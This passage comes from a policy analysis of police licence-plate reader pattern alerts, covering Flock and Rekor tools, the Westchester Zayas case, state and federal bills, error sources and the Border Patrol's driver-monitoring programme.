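Arrests for car theft rose by 15.9%. Police make an arrest in only about one car theft in ten, so the increase amounts to one or two extra arrests for every 100 stolen cars. The cameras may not have caused the whole increase. City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, described what appears to be the same study and noted that arrests began to rise in the months before the cameras went live. Departments often buy plate readers as part of a broader push against car theft, and other measures in that push could have led to some of the arrests.

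City Journal also reported that the cameras did not detectably speed up the return of stolen cars overall, although the cars police recovered typically came back about six hours sooner. This makes Flock's survey result look less impressive, because a department can truthfully say that Flock was involved in half its recoveries even if officers would have found most of those cars without it.

Researchers have also run randomised trials, which better account for other changes happening at the same time. In one such trial, Taylor, Koper and Woods (2012), in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, tested plate readers against car theft and found that the devices were achieving their most basic purpose. But a trial from 2012 provides little evidence about a national network that searches months of travel.

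None of these studies tests pattern alerts, and no published evaluation of the alerts seems to exist. Researchers studying car theft can use owners' reports to compare the number of thefts before and after police install cameras. There is no similar count of drug shipments, so it could be hard to show that pattern alerts had reduced them, even with a careful study. Researchers could more easily measure how often officers find evidence of a crime when they stop a flagged car, but police would need to record every alert and every stop that followed, including stops where officers found nothing.

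## The case for keeping plate readers under legal limits

Some legislators would let police keep plate readers but restrict what officers may do with the records. They reject both the ACLU's call to remove the cameras and the vendors' defence of pattern alerts. Judy Amabile, a Democratic state senator who sponsored such a bill in Colorado, told Denver7 that it set guardrails and was "not a ban on using these cameras". Flock told the station that it supports guardrails that keep the technology effective.

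The best argument for legal limits is that a law could forbid pattern alerts while keeping hot lists and history searches, which account for nearly all the documented benefits of plate readers. Opponents reply that limits fail in practice because the records still exist and officers evade the rules. How well a limit works also depends on which use of the cameras it covers, and several popular limits barely affect pattern alerts.

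### An imaginary alert

Suppose a hospital technician in eastern Washington state drives to Boise, Idaho, every second Friday to look after her father, and comes home on Sunday. After two months, software used by her local police classifies the four trips as typical of a drug courier and sends an alert. An officer looks up the car's earlier movements, waits for it on the highway and pulls her over for drifting across a lane line. He searches the car, finds nothing and lets her go.

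### Limits on purpose

When Washington's legislature passed its first law regulating plate readers in March 2026, at least 23 other states had regulated them since 2007, according to Government Technology. Connecticut has since followed with restrictions that took effect on 1 October, which Chen (2026) describes in *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws*.

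Washington's law would probably prevent the technician's alert. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) lets police compare plate readings with certain government databases, such as lists of missing people, and with plates that an officer has entered. The officer must first decide that the plate is relevant to investigating a vehicle that is stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, registered to someone with an outstanding warrant, or involved in a felony or gross misdemeanour. The technician's plate is in none of those databases and no officer had heard of her, so the police would have had no lawful purpose for running her trips through the software.

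The law gives less protection against a tip. If a federal agency ran the software and told local police that her car looked like a courier's, an officer could decide that the plate was relevant to a felony and enter it without asking a judge. Under the law, a match alone is not reasonable suspicion for a stop. The officer needs independent grounds, or must check the plate by eye and confirm that it is in one of the databases. A lane violation counts as independent grounds, so police could still make the pretext stop.

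Washington courts may not admit information that police obtained by knowingly breaking these rules. This exclusion, called suppression, would help a real courier more than the technician, because she had nothing in her car. She could sue for damages, but she would first have to learn that software had flagged her.

The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026), a draft for state legislators, is stricter. In criminal investigations, it allows police only hot-list checks unless they get a court order, and it excludes evidence from any violation, even an unknowing one. It would also stop the alert, but it would end most of the routine history searches detectives use to solve crimes. People who want to keep those searches would probably prefer Washington's version.

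### How long police keep the readings

Software can't find a pattern in readings that police have already deleted. A database with a seven-day limit would never hold more than one of the technician's trips, and one with Washington's 21-day limit would hold two at most. Arkansas state agencies can keep plate data for up to 150 days, according to WTOP's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025), so their databases could hold ten or eleven trips.

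Short retention does less against patterns that take only a day or two. Alek Schott, the oilfield salesman in the Texas lawsuit, had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs and returned the next day. Even the 48-hour limit in the ACLU's model bill might have left both legs of that trip on record. Software could also keep a running count of a car's trips after deleting the readings. The ACLU's bill covers such a count because it defines plate data to include anything "derived, or inferred" from a reader. Washington's definition refers to data the system collects, so it is less clear whether that covers a stored count.

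Police dislike very short retention limits. Darrell Lowe, the police chief of Redmond, Washington, told a hearing in January that a three-day limit "provides no investigative value and masquerades as privacy", according to Axios' *Washington eyes limits on license plate data* (2026). According to the American Immigration Council and IRIS, the ACLU of Washington and other advocates called the final 21-day limit a compromise, only marginally shorter than the 30 days that had been usual.

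Lowe has a point about crimes that come to light late, such as a burglary while the owners are on holiday. Flock's chief executive wrote that police do over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). That suggests a week is enough for most such searches. But the figure excludes searches for a known plate, where a detective may have more reason to look further back.

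Flock's seven-day default might not help the technician, because existing customers have to opt in, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason*. About 3% of Flock's police customers keep readings for more than 30 days, and the maximum is a year. The ACLU also worries about Evidence Mode, a feature that preserves readings tied to a case number. If it saved everything an officer searched, rather than just the relevant results, police could keep more data than before.

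### Warrants

EFF wants cities to shut the cameras down. Schwartz and Cao (2026) argue in *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data* that where the cameras remain, police should need a warrant to search stored readings. Courts are divided on whether the Constitution already requires a warrant, but legislators can require one either way.

A judge would almost certainly refuse a warrant based only on four trips to Boise, so the officer couldn't look up the technician's earlier movements. But the alert would already have given him roughly the same information. To stop the alert, the warrant rule would have to cover the software's search through everyone's trips. Police could hardly get a warrant for that, since they would have no particular car or crime to name.

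Amabile's bill in Colorado, SB 70, would require a warrant to search plate databases more than 72 hours after a crime, according to Stop Flock's *A Colorado Bill Takes Aim at Flock Cameras, Police Surveillance Technology*, which summarises a Colorado Sun article. It is unclear how this rule would apply to pattern alerts, because they start with no known crime from which to count the 72 hours. The bill, which has a Republican co-sponsor, had reached the Senate's appropriations committee by April.

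Police may object that a warrant comes too late for a moving car, since a kidnapper could cross a state line while a judge reads the application. An exception for emergencies deals with much of this problem, and officers can still put the kidnapper's plate on a hot list without searching old readings. The objection is weaker for pattern alerts, because a courier who travels every second Friday will probably be back in two weeks. Police could fairly say that the drugs are in the car today, but they could use those two weeks to look for other evidence.

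### Reasons, case numbers and audit logs

In September 2026 Flock told Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican investigating the company, that it had changed how officers justify a search. Instead of typing a reason into an open text box, they now pick from a menu of offences based on the FBI's crime-reporting categories. By the end of the year they will also have to enter a case number, except in emergencies. Flock had already applied the menu in California in December 2025, according to *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, by Colwell, a Flock executive.

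The ACLU doubts that such rules work. When Flock began blocking impermissible searches in 2025, officers found they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. The organisation argues that a menu of reasons just shows officers which answers are acceptable. Case numbers should be harder to fake, because a supervisor can check whether the case exists.

Neither requirement would stop the technician's alert, because no officer ran a search to produce it. The officer who then looks up her car can, without lying, choose a drug offence from the menu and open a case about the alert.

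Audit logs have the same gap. They can expose an officer who keeps looking up a former partner, but the search for the technician's car would look like ordinary police work. Washington's law requires agencies to keep these logs for two years and audit them annually. By December 2027, agencies must also start publishing a yearly report with the number of alerts, matches that led to stops or arrests, and prosecutions that followed. Those totals could be more useful than the logs for judging alerts, since a department with hundreds of stops and only a handful of prosecutions would need to explain the difference.

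The ACLU considers audits a weak check even on misuse by individual officers. Flock's Audit Assistance tool flags abnormal searches, and the company cites officers' arrests as evidence that it works. The ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95% of them or 5%. Flock says it keeps no "single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse". Internal audits also depend on the auditors' own conduct. The ACLU's *Fight Creepy ALPR Cameras* reports that a Milwaukee detective assigned to investigate an officer's alleged stalking through Flock was facing charges by July 2026 for allegedly misusing it too.

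### Limits on sharing with federal agencies

Since 2016, a California law, SB 34, has barred police from sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. Washington's new law forbids sharing except in court proceedings, but it allows other authorised state and local agencies direct access.

If the technician's alert came from a federal agency, Washington's rule would keep readings from local police cameras in that state out of the software. But her route also crosses Oregon and ends in Idaho, and cameras there could show the same car arriving every second Friday. The law restricts what Washington police give to a federal agency, but it doesn't clearly prevent them from acting on a tip from the agency.

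Police have also broken sharing rules for years before anyone stopped them. In 2021 the ACLU of Northern California sued the Marin County sheriff for sharing millions of drivers' locations with federal immigration agencies and hundreds of out-of-state agencies. The sheriff later agreed in a settlement to comply with SB 34. *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* (Stanley, 2025) reports that data from Evanston, Illinois, turned up in at least seven immigration searches despite a state ban. A public-records request in Pflugerville, Texas, showed that more than 400 agencies had accessed the city's Flock system, although only 83 had authorisation.

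Flock now lets a city choose the offences for which other agencies may search its cameras. A city that blocked immigration searches but allowed drug investigations would still permit the search for the technician's car.

### Telling the defence about an alert

A duty to disclose would require police or prosecutors to tell a defendant that an alert had led to the stop. The defence could then ask how the software chose the car and challenge the stop in court. Neither Washington's law nor the ACLU's model bill requires police to volunteer this information. Washington allows plate data in discovery, where each side gives the other its evidence under the ordinary court rules.

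The ACLU's bill would let a defendant ask police to preserve particular readings and then apply to a court for them. The request must name the plate or camera and the dates. Police would normally delete readings after 48 hours, so a driver arrested on Friday evening who first meets a lawyer on Monday could easily be too late, unless police had kept the readings as evidence. The ACLU's Massachusetts affiliate has published model motions that defence lawyers can use to seek and preserve surveillance records.

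A disclosure rule would also have to cover whoever sent the tip. In a whisper stop, the local officer may not know that software was involved, so he could honestly report that he had nothing to disclose. The technician would learn nothing either way, because prosecutors never charged her. A rule that officers must tell drivers at the roadside about an alert would inform her, though an officer on a drug case would have an obvious reason to resist it.

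### The bills in Congress

Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, introduced the FLAFO Act, a federal bill, on 24 September. TechSpot mentioned the bill in its October story on the ACLU article. According to Steube's *Rep. Steube Introduces FLAFO Act to Rein In Warrantless ‘Flock Safety’ Surveillance*, federal agencies would need a warrant to operate networked plate readers, access their data or share data with them. State and local police would have to adopt similar rules to qualify for Justice Department grants.

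The bill would probably stop a federal pattern alert because it covers operating the system as well as searching it. However, it has exceptions for immediate threats to life, safety and national security. Customs and Border Protection already cites national security to keep its operations secret, so courts might have to decide how far that exception goes.

Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would leave the cameras in place. It would limit data retention to ten days and require written approval before an officer searches, as well as regular audits by supervisors (Smalley, 2026, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*). Ten days of data would include only one of the technician's trips, so the retention limit would do more than the approval rule to prevent the alert about her.

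TechSpot also mentioned politicians who want to ban the technology. The most prominent proposal is the Ban Flock Act, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley released on 2 October. It would ban federal agencies from using plate readers of any brand and block federal funding for state and local governments that use them, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026). A town willing to go without federal money could keep its cameras and alerts.

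Two Republican-led bills also target federal use or funding:

- Tim Burchett's Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act would bar federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing plate readers. Agencies would have to delete any data they obtained within 30 days and could not use it in court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant*.
- The Flock-Off Act, from Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, would cut off federal money for the cameras and require the removal or shutdown of federally funded ones within 180 days. Police1's *Bipartisan ‘Flock-Off Act’ would block federal funding for ALPR systems* notes an exception for border security, which might protect the Border Patrol's program.

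In early October Smalley thought it unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for votes before the end of the year.

### Removing the cameras

Marlow, the ACLU lawyer who testified in September, told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people from plate readers. A ban goes further than necessary for someone who objects only to pattern alerts. A strict purpose limit could stop state and local police from running the alerts, and Congress could apply the same limit to federal agencies. But a limit works only if police obey it, and the sharing cases are some reason for a town to doubt that they will.

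Many towns have acted without waiting for new laws. El Cerrito, California, voted 3–2 in May 2026 not to renew its Flock contract, which the ACLU says will save the city $315,000 over three years. The ACLU's list of cancelled contracts, updated on 18 November, has 22 entries for August 2026 alone, although a few are places that turned down a contract or chose not to replace stolen cameras. The change is rapid but still involves a small share of the communities where Flock operates. Florida has acted at the state level, and agencies there were removing plate readers from state roads by September, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *License plate readers and traffic cameras* (2026).

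Smalley reported that some police departments had left Flock but signed with another plate-reader vendor. Tallahassee avoided this in September by suspending its contracts with both Flock and Motorola and voting to remove the cameras. A city that does switch could at least ask whether the new vendor's software produces pattern alerts, and ban them in the contract.

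## What the software does and who decides that a driver is suspicious

In the best-documented pattern search, police officers decided which trips looked like drug trafficking, and software found the cars that had made such trips. Stanley's claim that software generates suspicion is partly right about that case, because the officers had no reason to suspect the driver until the search turned up his car. But the idea that quick long-distance trips point to drug dealing came from the officers' own experience.

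Newer products may divide the decision about what is suspicious differently. Flock Safety itself seems to have chosen the pattern that triggers its Multi-State Insights alerts. In its experimental tool, OS Investigate, the company drafts questions, an officer can change them, and a language model interprets the result. It matters who chose the pattern because a defence lawyer can ask an officer in court why a two-hour visit is suspicious but can't ask a program, and the program's maker may keep the reasons secret.

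### From readings to an alert

According to Flock Safety's *What Is Traffic Analytics*, each of Flock's readings includes the plate, the state that issued it, the time and place, the car's make and an image of the car. That list doesn't include who was driving or the reason for the trip.

The imaginary hospital technician who visits her father in Boise every second weekend lives in Kennewick, Washington. Cameras in the two cities might produce these six readings of her car. The readings and the rules and scores that follow are invented, and all times are Pacific.

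| Reading | Date | Time | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friday 2 October | 5:05 p.m. | Kennewick, outbound |
| 2 | Friday 2 October | 9:30 p.m. | Boise, inbound |
| 3 | Sunday 4 October | 3:10 p.m. | Boise, outbound |
| 4 | Sunday 4 October | 7:40 p.m. | Kennewick, inbound |
| 5 | Friday 16 October | 5:20 p.m. | Kennewick, outbound |
| 6 | Friday 16 October | 9:50 p.m. | Boise, inbound |

Software first puts the readings in order and joins them into trips. Readings 1 and 2 become a drive of 4 hours 25 minutes. Readings 2 and 3 imply a stay of 41 hours 40 minutes in Boise, although during that time the car could have gone anywhere that had no camera.

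The software then calculates features, which are facts about the trips that it can compare across many cars. The technician made two trips to Idaho in 15 days, left at nearly the same hour both times, and stayed less than two days on the first visit. A program could also count how often one other car passed the same cameras within a few minutes of hers.

The simplest way to turn features into an alert is a fixed rule, a condition that somebody wrote. A rule that flags any car entering another state twice in 30 days would flag the technician's car, but one that flags cars starting home within 12 hours of arriving would not. Her driving is the same in both cases, so whoever writes the rule decides whether she is suspicious.

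A score adds up several features instead of requiring one condition. For example, a program might give a car two points for each interstate trip in the past month, two for using a highway that smugglers favour and three if any stay lasted under 12 hours. The technician would get six points. A salesman who made three interstate day trips along the same highway would get eleven, so he would rank above her. If police set the alert threshold at eight points, the software would report only him, and at six it would report both.

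For a statistical score, software calculates the points from past cases, such as cars in which police found drugs. A high score means that a car's travel resembles that of the cars in those cases. People still choose the past cases and the score that triggers an alert, but they may never have decided that a particular kind of trip is suspicious.

A language-model query starts with a question in ordinary English, such as "Which cars from Kennewick make regular short trips to Boise?" To search a database, the software needs numbers for "regular" and "short." If the model sets those numbers without showing them to the officer, the officer has chosen the general kind of travel to look for but not the cut-offs that determine which drivers match. A small change of wording could then produce a different list of drivers.

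### The Westchester search

*David Zayas's Motion to Suppress All Evidence Stemming from the Warrantless Search* (Gold and Thaxter, 2023) gives the fullest public account of a pattern search. Gold and Thaxter, who are Zayas's lawyers, were arguing for their client, but they attached the county's answers to a records request and a letter from the prosecutors, which make much of the account easier to trust.

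Sergeant Kyle McCarrick and other officers at Westchester County's Real Time Crime Center searched two years of readings for travel that they considered "consistent with interstate narcotics trafficking". They had no suspect or particular crime in mind. They relied on their belief, based on training and experience, that traffickers travel far to make a deal and then quickly go home.

The county used a program called Rekor Scout. Gold and Thaxter concluded from the government's description of the search that the officers had used a function called Interdiction Analysis. *Analytics & Reports*, a page of Rekor's current manual, explains how the function works. The user picks a range of dates and two or more cameras, sets a maximum travel time and chooses a state or province. The program then lists vehicles that passed those cameras within that time. An earlier version of the page that the lawyers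 cited, *What is on the Analytic Reports page*, gives the same steps.

Neither version mentions a suspicion score or a built-in profile of a drug trafficker. If the lawyers identified the right function, the software applied a fixed rule using criteria that the officers entered. A supermarket could use the same rule to list delivery vans that travelled from one depot to another within an hour.

The lawyers describe two trips that police considered suspicious. On 16 October 2020 Zayas's car went south through Scarsdale at 12:44 p.m. and north through Yonkers at 3:31 p.m. On 21 August 2021 cameras recorded it going south through Rye at 8:17 a.m. and then in Yonkers at 9:10 a.m. Police also knew of other trips but, according to the lawyers, noted nothing specific that made those suspicious. Two quick visits ten months apart are a weak pattern, though the nine trips that Brewster found in a prosecutor's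 filing make it look somewhat stronger.

After the pattern search, officers looked into Zayas using other data and then put his plate on a hot list. On 10 March 2022 a camera recorded the car and the system notified McCarrick. He told Officer David DiRienzo, who followed Zayas and pulled him over. The final alert was therefore an ordinary hot-list match, although the plate was on the list because of the pattern search. Officers had at least one chance to drop the matter before that alert.

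The readings from that afternoon suggest that Zayas was driving at a normal speed. Two cameras about 7.6 miles apart recorded his car at roughly 2:42 and 2:51 p.m. At the speed limits prosecutors supplied for each stretch of road between the cameras, the drive would have taken almost nine minutes. He could have averaged a little over the limit, because the times are rounded, and he could have sped briefly, because the readings show only his average speed.

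*AI Traffic Surveillance Can Link Your Driving Patterns to Criminal Behavior* (DeMattia, 2023) reports that police found 112 grams of crack cocaine, $34,000 in cash and a handgun in the search. Gizmodo Australia reported that Zayas later pleaded guilty to a drug trafficking charge. Both outlets drew on Brewster's story in Forbes, and both credited the software with flagging him as suspicious. DeMattia wrote that it had "correctly identified criminal activity", but a program like the one in Rekor's manual would only have identified a car that passed certain cameras within a certain time.

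Nobody outside the police seems to know how many other cars the search turned up. If it listed five cars and one belonged to a trafficker, the officers' theory was a good one, but if it listed 5,000, they may mostly have been lucky with Zayas. Prosecutors wrote that the county police kept no separate report identifying his car. Gold and Thaxter doubted this because Rekor's program stores each report automatically. Such a report would probably be the most useful document in the case, since it could show the exact search terms and every car that matched.

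The lawyers wrote that police had searched the travels of "hundreds of millions" of people, which is much too high. They compared the number of plates scanned each week with the county's weekly traffic and arrived at 11%. They then took 11% of the 1.68 billion stored readings, about 185 million, as the number of different vehicles. But 11% is a rough estimate of the share of traffic the cameras scanned. It can't be used to count different vehicles, because one commuter could account for hundreds of readings. A total of 185 million would also be well over half the vehicles registered in the United States. The search did cover everyone in the database, but that must be far fewer people.

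The county put few limits on what officers could look for. When asked what purposes justified access to the data, it said department policy required a legitimate law-enforcement purpose. Gold and Thaxter found no specific guidance on plate data in the department's manual. Prosecutors knew of no memorandum on how the county and federal agencies should jointly identify cars with patterns suggesting drug trafficking. As far as the documents show, no judge or senior official had approved the pattern before officers searched everyone's travel for it. Motorists and civil-rights groups sued over the county's records in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Motorists Sue NY County Over 1.6 Billion License Plate Scans* (2026), and the records are still in dispute.

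A guide for defence lawyers from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) describes pattern searches in general the same way, saying that an officer first assumes that a kind of driving signals crime and then checks the records of every driver in the database for it. Thaxter works for the association, so this isn't an independent view, but it fits what the official replies show about Westchester.

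Police can also decide that a driver is suspicious without pattern software. In *The People of the State of New York v. Paul Thomas* (2026), a county court decision, a state police investigator had a tip from Vermont about a driver. He looked up the car's history, saw several short trips to New York City, and concluded that the car was involved in crime. He then entered the plate in Westchester's system so that it would alert him when the car came past. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Track a Man Across State Lines* quotes a charging document in which Wisconsin deputies cited a driver's frequent trips to Michigan, where marijuana is legal. In both cases an officer judged one car's history suspicious, so any criticism of that reasoning applies to the officer rather than to software.

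### Flock's alerts and searches

Multi-State Insights may differ because it alerts police without their running a search. Flock Safety describes it as one of several "AI-powered" features, but once the cameras have read the plates, a program only has to check whether the same plate appears in more than one state. The feature covers the past 30 days, according to Police1's *Flock Safety launches new AI-powered tools to accelerate police investigations*. Neither account explains what makes a car one of the "suspect vehicles" that police are alerted to.

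If police already want those cars, the feature is a modest addition to the hot list. If the software picks them out, it must use some condition beyond crossing a state line, because huge numbers of people commute across one in places like Kansas City. Flock's announcement doesn't specify that condition, which would determine which drivers count as suspicious. It might be a minimum number of crossings or a link to places where crimes had occurred.

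Another feature in the same announcement, Plate Swap Insights, is much easier to defend. It identifies plates that have appeared on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days. A plate belongs on one vehicle, so a real match suggests that somebody has stolen or copied it. Both features search readings of cars that nobody had reported, but this one looks for a likely crime rather than legal travel to another state.

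Flock's new default is to keep readings for seven days, and it is unclear how a 30-day alert works for an agency that uses that setting. The software would have only a week of that agency's data, unless Flock also stores a summary of where each car has been.

Flock's older pattern tools run only when an officer starts them. The company introduced two of them in 2021, in a package that cost $2,500 to $5,000 a year, according to Government Technology's *Flock Safety Gives Users Expanded Vehicle Location Abilities*. One searches for cars seen at several places, such as the scenes of a series of burglaries. Motorola Solutions sells a similar tool.

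The other tool is convoy search, which starts from one plate. In the magazine's example, two thieves drive together to a car, steal it and leave in two vehicles. Police who enter the stolen car's plate might find the car that the thieves arrived in.

i2 Group's *Convoy Analysis*, a manual for another company's software, gives an idea of how such a search works. The user enters the target's plate and a time window, such as five minutes. The program finds every reading of the target and collects the other plates that the cameras recorded within five minutes of it. The user can then keep only the plates that appear most often.

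The time window makes a big difference because five minutes on a busy road at rush hour could include hundreds of cars. Counting repeat appearances would remove most of them, but neighbours who leave for work at the same time would stay on the list. Have I Been Flocked's *Search Types*, a critics' guide to the company's software, warns that the links may be coincidental. An officer chooses the first car in a convoy search, but the software can then add drivers whom nobody suspected.

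Flock also sells a product that may combine such searches with automatic alerts. Flock Safety's *Investigations Manager*, a listing on a software marketplace, advertises "exception-based reporting for vehicles following patterns of criminal activity". Shops use similar software to find cashiers who give an unusual number of refunds, usually by comparing each cashier's total with a preset limit. If Flock uses "exception-based reporting" in the same sense, its product probably relies on fixed rules too. The listing doesn't describe the patterns or identify who sets them.

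Flock may have designed Investigations Manager at least partly for shops, although Stanley took it to be a tool for police departments. The listing also mentions a connection to ThinkLP, a program that retailers' security departments use to manage cases. A shop's security staff can't pull anyone over, although they can pass a lead to the police.

### OS Investigate

The product closest to Stanley's description is Flock's OS Investigate, formerly called Nightshift. Wired reporters Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron published an investigation of it in August 2026. Working with a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi, they rebuilt the tool's interface from code they found on Flock's login pages, but they could not use the tool itself.

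Flock was testing OS Investigate with a small group of police agencies at the time, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. The company told Wired that the tool was separate from its plate-reader technology, helped investigators work with information their agencies could already access, and might change before general release. Gizmodo did not connect the tool to any particular traffic stop, so it is better evidence of what Flock wants to sell than of why police have pulled drivers over so far.

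Officers type requests in ordinary English or choose from 69 built-in prompts, which they can edit. Of the prompts Wired examined, 19 focus on patterns and 14 need no plate, name or physical description, according to *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026). An officer can enter a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and get back the vehicles or people that fit.

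One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. This could help an officer investigating thefts from particular shops, but a search of every shop in town would return much of the population. Another prompt lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past 14 days, to find likely witnesses. That is a sensible way to find them, but it could also put a burglar's neighbours on a list of drivers connected with the burglary.

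A search can start with arrest records instead of travel. One prompt is a request to find people arrested more than twice in two years, map their homes and produce a detailed "workup" on three of them. The tool can also draw on emergency-call logs and ballistics results. Seeing a driver's old arrests next to a list of his trips may make an officer find the trips more suspicious.

Which driver comes up can therefore depend on Flock, which wrote the standard prompts, on the officer, who chooses and edits one, and on the software, which carries it out. The Wired reporters couldn't see from the code what instructions the AI model is given or what checks Flock's servers apply, and how much the software decides depends on these. If the model only turns a request into a database search, OS Investigate is a more convenient version of Rekor's form. If it also judges which of the resulting drivers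 look suspicious, part of the suspicion comes from the software, as Stanley says.

Some of the design choices could protect innocent drivers. The system leaves out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and vans owned by businesses, which make long or repetitive journeys for obvious reasons. This would spare many people who drive for a living, but not a sales representative or home-care nurse who uses a private car. The system also asks officers for a reason, but it appears to accept a single word.

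Another Flock search tool does warn users that its AI can make mistakes, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which found no real way for an officer to judge how inaccurate a result might be. Wired reconstructed this tool too, and it seems to be separate from OS Investigate because it searches camera images for vehicles and people. Officers can rate the results, and the system uses their ratings to refine the list. This works fairly well when an officer searches for a white pickup with a ladder, because the officer can check the picture. If Flock used the same method for suspicious travel, officers would mostly be rating whether a driver looked guilty to them.

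### Wrong plates, missing cameras and other people's cars

A pattern can be wrong before anybody interprets it, because the software can misread a plate, for example by taking a blurred 8 for a B. In its answers to the records request, Westchester County said that each reading contains what the system "believes" the plate's characters and issuing state to be. One random misreading rarely creates a pattern, because the software would have to make the same mistake several times, but it could add a place to a car's history where the car had never been.

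Misidentifying the state that issued a plate could do more harm to a multi-state alert. Different states can issue plates with the same characters, so the software has to tell the cars apart by the plate's design or by the vehicle. If it gets the state wrong, it could combine an Ohio driver's trips with those of a stranger in Georgia, and they would look like one car constantly traveling between the two states. Plate Swap Insights could similarly report a stolen plate when there were just two cars with similar plates. An officer could often catch these mistakes by looking at the photographs, if the agency still had them.

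Missing readings are probably more common than false ones. The county said its weekly total varied with the weather and broken equipment. Suppose, for illustration, that each camera correctly records 95% of the cars that pass it. The chance of getting all six of the technician's readings would be 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. In practice the gaps would be less evenly spread, because a broken camera misses every car until somebody repairs it.

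A missed camera reading can make an ordinary trip look odd. If the Boise camera missed the technician's arrival on Friday and recorded only her departure on Sunday, a crude program that measured her stay as the time between her first and last readings there would get zero and report a quick turnaround. Officers can make the same mistake. One took a lack of readings in New Orleans as a sign that Grace Knowles had not been there.

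Even accurate and complete plate readings can't show who was driving a car. The judge made this point in *The People of the State of New York v. Paul Thomas*, where an investigator had accused Thomas of lying about his movements. The investigator said that Thomas claimed to have been in Vermont until 15 February 2025, but that plate readings showed his car leaving on the 13th. The judge watched the body-camera recording, heard Thomas talk about being in New York City after surgery, and could not find the alleged lie. Prosecutors had not given the court the readings, and the judge added that someone else could have been driving the car anyway.

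Rental cars make this problem worse. If ten families each rent the same car for a trip to the Mexican border, its travel history looks like that of a smuggler who makes the trip often. The software could exclude rental companies' cars, but police might not want that because smugglers rent cars too. A couple who share a car can have a milder version of the same problem if one commutes to the next state and the other often visits a sister across a different border.

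Finally, a trip can be innocent even when the readings are complete and the right person is driving. Gold and Thaxter mention a lawyer with a short court hearing, a patient seeing a distant specialist and a reporter meeting a source. They add that some traffickers keep homes in several states and stay for long periods, so a search for quick trips would miss them. Better cameras can't fix either problem, because both come from the assumption that a short visit suggests a drug deal. The number of innocent drivers an alert picks out depends heavily on how common innocent short trips are.

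### What vendors and police have not disclosed

Most of Stanley's 2025 complaint about Flock's undisclosed logic and error rates still stands. In its public descriptions of Multi-State Insights, Flock doesn't give the criteria or make clear whether the feature uses a fixed rule or a statistical score, although a fixed rule would be enough to do what Flock describes. Outsiders have seen the prompts for OS Investigate but not the instructions behind them. No vendor seems to have published a measurement of what share of the drivers its pattern tools flag are innocent.

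The Westchester case shows that a vendor's openness isn't enough. Anyone can read Rekor's manual and see which boxes an officer fills in, but not what the officers in this case entered or how many cars the software returned. The county and prosecutors were in a better position than Rekor to provide that information, so disclosure rules that covered only companies would have done little for Zayas's lawyers. The Border Patrol writes the patterns it uses, and it hasn't published its criteria either.

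A vendor would also find it hard to calculate error rates alone. Flock could measure how often its cameras misread a plate by comparing the software's readings with photographs that people had checked. But it can't calculate how often a pattern alert points to an innocent driver unless police departments share the results of the stops. Until they do, a company can honestly say it has no figure for how often its alerts are wrong.

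## The Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers and the Bexar County verdict

The US Border Patrol runs the best-documented program for stopping drivers because of their travel patterns. Its agents watch plate readings from much of the country, pick out vehicles and often ask local police to find a traffic reason to stop them. On 28 September 2026, a federal jury in San Antonio found Bexar County, Texas, liable for such a stop. A sheriff's deputy had pulled over Alek Schott after a Border Patrol tip, searched his truck and found nothing.

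The verdict was based on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom, though several headlines presented it as a ruling against surveillance.

### Cameras in traffic barrels

Most of what the public knows about the program comes from the Associated Press investigation that PBS carried in November 2025. The reporters interviewed eight anonymous former officials and read thousands of pages of court and government records. They also obtained camera permits and messages between officers, which means much of the account doesn't rely on the anonymous sources.

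Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, got authority for a domestic plate-reader program in 2017. It said then that it might hide readers along a smuggling route for a set period and remove them once the investigation ended. Permits from Arizona and Michigan show that it often hides them in the orange and yellow barrels used at roadworks. In October 2025 a photographer visited the sites named in more than two dozen Arizona permit applications and found most of the hidden equipment still there. Some of the cameras look fairly permanent, but an investigation can last for years, so this doesn't prove that the agency broke its word.

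The Border Patrol usually works within 100 miles of a land or sea border. One of its cameras near Phoenix was more than 120 miles from Mexico, and others covered metropolitan Detroit and traffic heading from Michigan towards Chicago. The agency said that the law allows it to operate anywhere in the United States.

The Border Patrol also uses other organisations' cameras. The Drug Enforcement Administration gives it access to a national network, and since 2020 it has had authority to use private companies' systems. Local police also supply readings, some from cameras bought with grants from a federal program called Operation Stonegarden. In 2021 the sheriff of Ward County, Texas, applied for money to buy a "covert, mobile" reader that would send its data to a Border Patrol intelligence unit. Congress has set aside $450 million for Stonegarden over four years, up from $342 million in the previous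 four, although the grants also pay for drones and overtime.

### What agents look for

Border Patrol agents have treated drivers as suspicious for using back roads, driving a rental car or making a short trip to the border region. A former official said the agency also checks whether drivers seem to be avoiding its highway checkpoints. A rental car means very little by itself, but avoiding checkpoints is probably the best of these signs, since few people take a long detour around one by accident.

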